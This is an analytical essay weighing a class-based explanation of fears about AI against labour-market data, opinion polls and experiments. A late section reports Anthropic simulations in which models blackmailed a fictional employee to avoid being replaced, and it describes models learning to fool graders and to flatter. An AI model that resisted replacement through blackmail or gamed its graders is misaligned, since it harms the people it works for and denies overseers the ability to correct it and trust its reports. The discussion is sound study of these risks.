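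The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company had automated much of the checking of its engineers' work, because developers were producing more code than their colleagues could read. This is close to what Blix and Glimmer describe at Amazon, except that nobody at the company had planned it as a way to control staff.

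More code doesn't always mean more useful software, and He and colleagues say that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes. An employer who counts code changes may therefore overestimate what the tools have added. This is compatible with Blix and Glimmer's claim that employers can put pressure on workers with a tool that delivers less than the employers think, but it isn't evidence that they do.

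He and colleagues had no data on pay, so we can't tell from their study who received the gain. Some of it went to the companies that sell AI. Spending on one coding tool alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or more than $10,000 a year. If the developers' pay stayed flat while their output doubled, Blix could reasonably say that the employer and its suppliers kept the proceeds. But that would be a complaint about how people share productivity gains, not about deskilling.

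### Jobs that never appeared

Employment data cover far more people but provide less evidence about causes. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new organisation that helps workers adapt to AI. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The 1.5 million shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

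In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed across the economy. This is the report's best evidence that AI contributed to the shortfall, because higher interest rates would presumably have reduced junior hiring elsewhere too. But many of the industries that use AI most also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. The report lists both interest rates and the end of that hiring boom as possible causes. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, blames both AI and a long-term oversupply of graduates.

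It is hard to blame AI for the whole decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and few employers could have reorganised their offices around it. AI may well explain more of the later losses than of the early ones, but we can't tell that from a single figure for the whole period.

Even if AI caused all of the shortfall, deskilling and productivity growth would both remain possible explanations. An employer might advertise fewer junior jobs because its senior staff work faster, or because a cheap tool does the junior work badly. To tell these apart, one would need to know how pay and the quality of the work changed.

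Fortune (2026) reported data from the consultancy PwC showing that employers now ask for more sophisticated skills in entry-level jobs. That isn't clear evidence against deskilling, which Blix defines by pay. A company that demands more from its recruits but pays them as beginners would still fit his definition. PwC's chief AI officer in the United States, Dan Priest, warned against assuming that employers are using AI as a pretext, and skill requirements alone can't show whether they are.

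Pay doesn't always follow employment, either. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) discuss accounting clerks, whose routine tasks seemed certain forty years ago to go to computers. Employment in the occupation has since fallen by 32%, but the wages of those who remain have risen by 39%, because the job became more specialised and more selective. Computers took over the ordinary part of the job and left the part that needed scarce skill. Nearly the reverse happened to Blix's machinist, who lost the scarce skill. AI could have either effect, depending on the occupation, so counting lost jobs is a poor way to test a prediction about wages.

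A simpler mechanism gives the prediction about wages some support. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues in an essay Irwin and Brown quote that workers in a tight job market get more offers and can demand better pay. The reverse should hold for graduates competing for fewer junior jobs. Employers benefit from that competition whether AI, interest rates or a surplus of graduates caused it. The fast-fashion prediction is harder to test because hiring figures don't measure what translations now cost or how good they are.

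### Professionals and the labour movement

Blix hopes these pressures will push professionals to the left. He says nineteenth-century socialists expected factories to make wages more equal and so unite workers. Repeated deskilling divided them instead, because at each stage some people earned more by helping to make others cheaper to employ. Blix thinks much of the middle class owes its position to this. If AI now makes professionals cheaper to employ too, they will have an economic reason to oppose capitalism that many of them lacked. He warns that if the left doesn't win them over, the right will direct their anger at people who did nothing to cause it.

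Blix proposes starting from workers' pride in good work. Teachers and therapists often accept lower pay for a job they find meaningful, and doctors with no interest in socialism still want their patients to recover. Because AI threatens both quality and pay, he suggests that professional bodies such as bar associations, which already deal with standards, could also take up labour organising. Hollywood writers won a contract in 2023 that bars studios from using AI to replace them, which shows that skilled workers can win such limits, though the writers already had a union.

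Damage Magazine puts the unionisation rate in US professional occupations at 14.7%, against about 10% for all employees. It calculates that if AI eliminated 30% of professional jobs, unions would lose 1.65 million members and their share of the workforce would fall to 8.9%, which it calls bad but survivable. The calculation assumes that people who lose these jobs find other work without a union. Unions following Blix's strategy would then have to recruit more than a million and a half new members just to make up the loss.

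If employers respond to AI mainly by not hiring, the people who lose most are graduates who have never entered the profession, while its existing members may hardly notice. A bar association can protect its members' incomes by making it harder to become a lawyer, which would leave those graduates worse off. Pride in professional standards could lead members to support that policy just as easily as it could lead them to support a union.

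Blix and Glimmer are more confident about programmers. In *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley’s Overlords*, published in Jacobin soon after Donald Trump's second inauguration, they argued that tech workers could still bring the industry to a halt. A strike works only if the employer can't manage without the strikers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, and a third of them went through without human review. Its developers still direct the tools, but a few who kept working during a strike could now do much more of the strikers' work than in early 2025.

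## Who fears what, and whether explaining a fear answers it

Blix and Glimmer use their account of work to explain why the story of an AI takeover frightens people in very different jobs. Their clearest case is the Amazon warehouse, where software now scores workers, who can still lose their jobs over a bad score. In the interview with Convergence, Blix grants that the software isn't in charge, because a manager still receives the numbers and the company sets the aims. But he says people feel the last link in a chain of command most strongly, so the worker experiences the score as a machine's power. A film about machines taking over everywhere only extends what that worker already experiences on the job.

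Blix thinks executives recognise something else in the story. He assumes that most rich people would prefer a habitable planet but can't imagine giving up their wealth and power, so climate breakdown seems inevitable to them, just as humanity's doom does in the story about AI. This is speculative, and some prominent executives don't fit it. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely quotes Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction as "sentimental nonsense". Blix knows that some rich people think of AI as a successor species, but his explanation of why executives fear AI doesn't apply to those who welcome being succeeded by it.

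Blix and Glimmer explain the fears of managers and professionals through Skynet, the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They ask why software that watches warehouse workers reminds people of Skynet when a robot that stocks the shelves doesn't, although the robot's task is harder. They answer that supervising people ranks above moving boxes, and that society treats high rank as a sign of intelligence. If software can do the supervisor's job, intelligence no longer seems to justify the supervisor's rank. In a passage that Villarreal quotes, they write that people higher up find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death".

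Some professionals do feel this loss of standing. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) opens with a software engineer who dreads hearing "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" when his team is stuck. He minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority, not that Claude finds an impressive solution within minutes. But he fears becoming interchangeable, and nothing in the anecdote suggests that he therefore expects machines to kill anyone. Blix and Glimmer need the first fear to lead to the second, and in the Skynet passage they assert that it does without giving evidence.

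Villarreal doubts that people fear workplace surveillance more than robots. He points to the comments under YouTube videos by Boston Dynamics, a company that builds agile robots. These comments are poor evidence of what most people fear, but they are better evidence than the Skynet passage contains. He thinks people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose, so a robot becomes more alarming as it becomes more dexterous. He adds that Blix and Glimmer remark, in an aside, that anxiety about robots comes from fear of lower-class uprisings. If so, the shelf-stacking robot should frighten people at the top at least as much as the surveillance software does.

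Another, simpler reason to associate surveillance with Skynet is that software that watches and ranks people has power over them, whereas a robot that stacks shelves does not. People at the bottom of a company can see this as easily as people near the top. To support a class-based explanation, Blix and Glimmer would need to show that professionals fear automated supervision more than other workers do.

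### Fear of AI by income, occupation and country

One poll comes close to testing this. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked 1,397 American adults in March whether they would take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, assigned their tasks and set their schedule. They also asked about daily life and jobs, and compared white-collar with blue-collar workers.

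| Answer | White-collar | Blue-collar |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to have an AI supervisor | 88% | 81% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 50% | 59% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 71% | 73% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI may make my own job obsolete | 32% | 22% |

The difference in the first row is in the direction the Skynet passage predicts, but it is small. The margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for all employed adults and larger for each group. Answers by household income follow a similar pattern, with 85% unwilling above $200,000 and 75% below $50,000, but people with little money are less able to turn down a job, whoever the supervisor is. Since 80% of all adults were unwilling, dislike of a machine boss seems to depend little on class.

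If AI mainly benefits owners at workers' expense, people with less money should expect more harm from it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that they do: 59% of people in households below $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 30% in households above $200,000. A year later the figures were 60% and 41%. But income is a rough substitute for class as Blix and Glimmer define it, because a highly paid surgeon works for a living and a landlord with a modest income lives from assets. Richer people also had more experience of AI as a useful tool. In 2026, 62% of employed people in the top income group used it for work, compared with 11% in the bottom group.

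Answers to a question about who controls AI fit the thesis less well. If people fear what owners will do to them with technology, the well-off should be more likely to feel that AI's developers are on their side. But 48% of the top income group said the people and organisations leading AI development don't represent their interests, as did 45% of the bottom group. Blix and Glimmer could reply that very few people on $200,000 a year own an AI company, and that Chiang's remark about capitalism using technology "against us" gives reason to expect distrust this broad.

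The last row of the table fits Blix and Glimmer's economic argument better. They think AI is now doing to professionals what earlier machines did to machinists, so we would expect white-collar workers to worry more about their own jobs, and they do. But most workers who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs aren't worried about their own, so their pessimism can't come simply from a threat they feel at work.

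These questions don't concern extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Blix and Glimmer's thesis would predict something like this, since people can respond to a story without treating it as a forecast. But voters limited to two issues might choose rent and health care even if they sincerely expect a catastrophe.

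Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, explain the weak response to extinction warnings without mentioning class. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't imagine themselves in the scenarios. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health. The result about jobs fits Blix and Glimmer's argument, but the results about relationships and mental health suggest that closeness to daily life matters more than any connection with capitalism.

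Comparisons between countries don't help the thesis much. Blix and Glimmer link fears of AI to neoliberalism, so they should expect the most fear where governments leave the most to markets. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a paper on Latin America, cites research in which Europeans were more sceptical of AI than people in emerging economies, many of which protect workers less. Within Europe, attitudes were most positive in Finland and Poland and least positive in France, although Finland and France both have large welfare states. But general attitudes to AI are only a loose guide to fear of a takeover, and countries differ in many other ways.

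Even the effect of education is unclear. *Will AI Take My Job?* calls education a robust predictor of attitudes, with better-educated people less anxious, but *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) notes that earlier surveys found no consistent pattern for education or income. The large income gap in the Quinnipiac polls may therefore depend on what the pollsters asked.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

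Researchers have tested one of the book's predictions by experiment. Blix and Glimmer write that when humanity's survival is at stake, concerns about the harms AI already does are "easily brushed aside". If they are right, people who have just read extinction warnings should worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

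The extinction headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. In the second, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the distraction argument. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment.

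These experiments are good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whatever sounds worst. They are much weaker evidence about newspapers, regulators and charities, which do have limited pages, time and money. Reading five headlines once is also different from reading them for years. Blix and Glimmer don't specify who dismisses the present harms, and if they mean legislators, these experiments don't test the claim.

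### From the cause of a fear to its truth

Even if the class readings were right, they would explain why people are afraid without showing that the fear is mistaken. To get from one to the other, Blix and Glimmer would need a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. They don't set one out, but it would run roughly as follows:

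1. Many people believe that AI could destroy or subjugate humanity because the story matches their experience of capitalism.
2. The story would match that experience whether or not advanced AI was dangerous.
3. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, and have no other reason for it, they aren't justified in holding it.
4. So, unless they have another reason, these people aren't justified in believing that AI could destroy or subjugate humanity.

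The survey evidence for the first premise is thin. The second is hard for Blix and Glimmer in particular to defend. If competition for profit leads companies to build dangerous systems carelessly, then a person's experience of capitalism, such as watching an employer cut corners on safety, is some evidence of how AI companies will behave and so is relevant to whether the fear is true.

Even if every premise is true, the argument only undermines the beliefs of people who have no other reason for them. That may include many of the 27% in Jain's poll, since most voters have probably never read a detailed argument about AI risk. It doesn't undermine the belief of anyone who relies on Bostrom's argument that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off. A critic would have to find a false premise or a bad inference in Bostrom's argument to answer them. And even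 for people who merely absorbed the story, the argument doesn't show that their belief is false.

Villarreal's most serious objection is that the book hardly engages with such reasoning. He says people in the AI-safety movement have spent almost twenty years producing a large body of essays and videos on why AI would get out of control. He also thinks class anxiety is too neat an explanation for their fear, because the movement began among socially isolated teenagers interested in science who met on online forums such as LessWrong, not among ambitious Silicon Valley professionals. This is a fair point against Blix and Glimmer's account of where the fear came from, but neither the teenagers' loneliness nor a manager's fear of demotion would show whether the fear is justified.

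Other critics of the movement have appealed to its origins. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to people who dismiss existential risk, quotes a *Washington Post* article that described the risk as "derived from thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues instead that, although there is plenty to say about Eliezer Yudkowsky's personality and the politics of the AI industry, none of it is worth discussing when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction. That goes a little too far, because a speaker's interests matter when listeners have to take a claim on trust, as they do when a company describes a system that outsiders can't examine.

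Doubts about AI risk have causes too, so if explaining the origin of a belief were enough to refute it, the doubts would be refuted along with the fears. An investor in AI companies gains if the public thinks the danger is imaginary, and a socialist may be too quick to accept an explanation in which capitalism is to blame. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They might worry more if they knew more, or they might not have read about the danger because they already found it implausible.

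The best defence of Blix and Glimmer is that they ask why stories resonate, and say only that speculation about superintelligence is "often" about AI as capital. On this reading, they don't need to refute Bostrom. But at the end of the first chapter they go further, warning that stories about AI can hide "the real mechanisms that threaten us", by which they mean capitalism and class. Blix also tells Convergence that if billionaires interpret the nightmares, everyone else may end up "fighting windmills". Don Quixote mistook windmills for giants, so the comparison works only if the feared dangers from AI aren't real. That is a claim about AI, and Blix and Glimmer can't support it by explaining why audiences find stories frightening.

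### Evidence from training and testing

Some reasons for concern come from how developers train AI models and how the models behave. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that training could produce systems that people can't control. Developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the scoring is imperfect, an attempt that fools the grader can score as high as one that does the task. Christiano fears that models will learn to fool the grader instead of learning to help people.

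Experts disagree about how much danger follows from this, but researchers can check whether models exploit their graders. The problem doesn't depend on who owns the laboratory, because a public institute that used the same flawed scores would reward the same behaviour.

AI companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test whether models will do harm when they get the chance. In Anthropic's simulations, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an employee of a fictional firm to avoid being replaced. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was unethical and did it anyway.

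The researchers built these situations to leave the models few good options, so the results are a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see, and blackmail in a simulation is far from human extinction. The models' outputs also sometimes include statements that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Still, the results are direct evidence of how models behaved, whatever people feel about their employers. They are also a reason not to treat a model's fluent statements about harm as a guide to what it will do.

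### Writers who take both dangers seriously

Blix and Glimmer could fairly ask why companies keep building such systems. Lovely makes that question central to his 2024 article without dismissing the danger. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary for his newsletter Obsolete, he writes that an obedient AI that could do most human work would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages, toilet breaks or union. Each copy would be so profitable that companies would run enormous numbers of them. By the time such a system could threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and it might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange. In this argument, profit is why people fail to stop a dangerous machine. Left-wing friends tell Lovely that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, which he finds "not exactly reassuring".

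Lovely's 2026 book *Obsolete* treats the replacement of human workers as a political problem. According to Jacobin, he notes that disputes over AI have put Elon Musk on the same side as the Service Employees International Union, and against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen. Blix and Glimmer could say that, as their thesis predicts, Musk and the union have different reasons. But it would be hard to guess from people's class which side they will take.

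Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs against AI companies, separates two kinds of risk in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026). He argues that AI as a new technology creates new risks, such as easier hacking, while AI as a "capitalist instrument" speeds up existing trends, such as the concentration of wealth. He worries more about the second kind because it doesn't require AI to malfunction. If AI replaces workers as its makers intend, people will lose the bargaining power their labour gave them and may come to depend on AI companies for basic goods. A company could cut off its critics, whereas a government can't stop someone's unemployment benefit for criticising it. He compares the result to Gulf oil states, which give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government.

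Butterick calls the habit of thinking about AI through films the "Skynet fallacy", because film plots favour spectacle over the slow, boring harms he expects. His view here is close to Blix and Glimmer's, and the extinction in his title is that of democracy. He calls literal human extinction "esoteric" and compares it to a lightning strike, but he doesn't argue that it is that unlikely. Unrealistic film plots don't show that it is, and people protect buildings against lightning even though strikes are rare.

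In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published in August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that people should keep the two sets of problems apart. They quote Chiang's remark and then imagine an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could give the doctor more time with each patient, or managers could assign the doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine how the managers use it.

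Schneier and Sanders don't discuss extinction, and one reader of Schneier's blog objected that some abilities, such as cheap and easy hacking, are dangerous whoever has them. Other problems come from both the technology and its developers' choices. Schneier and Sanders class chatbots' flattery as a technological problem, but they also say that developers choose to train models that please users. Flattery would also follow from Christiano's account of training, because a model that gets higher scores for approval learns to win approval. Schneier and Sanders's example of a better path is Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower. Public ownership removes the motive to flatter customers for profit, but engineers still need a way to tell a helpful answer from one that merely pleases the person scoring it.
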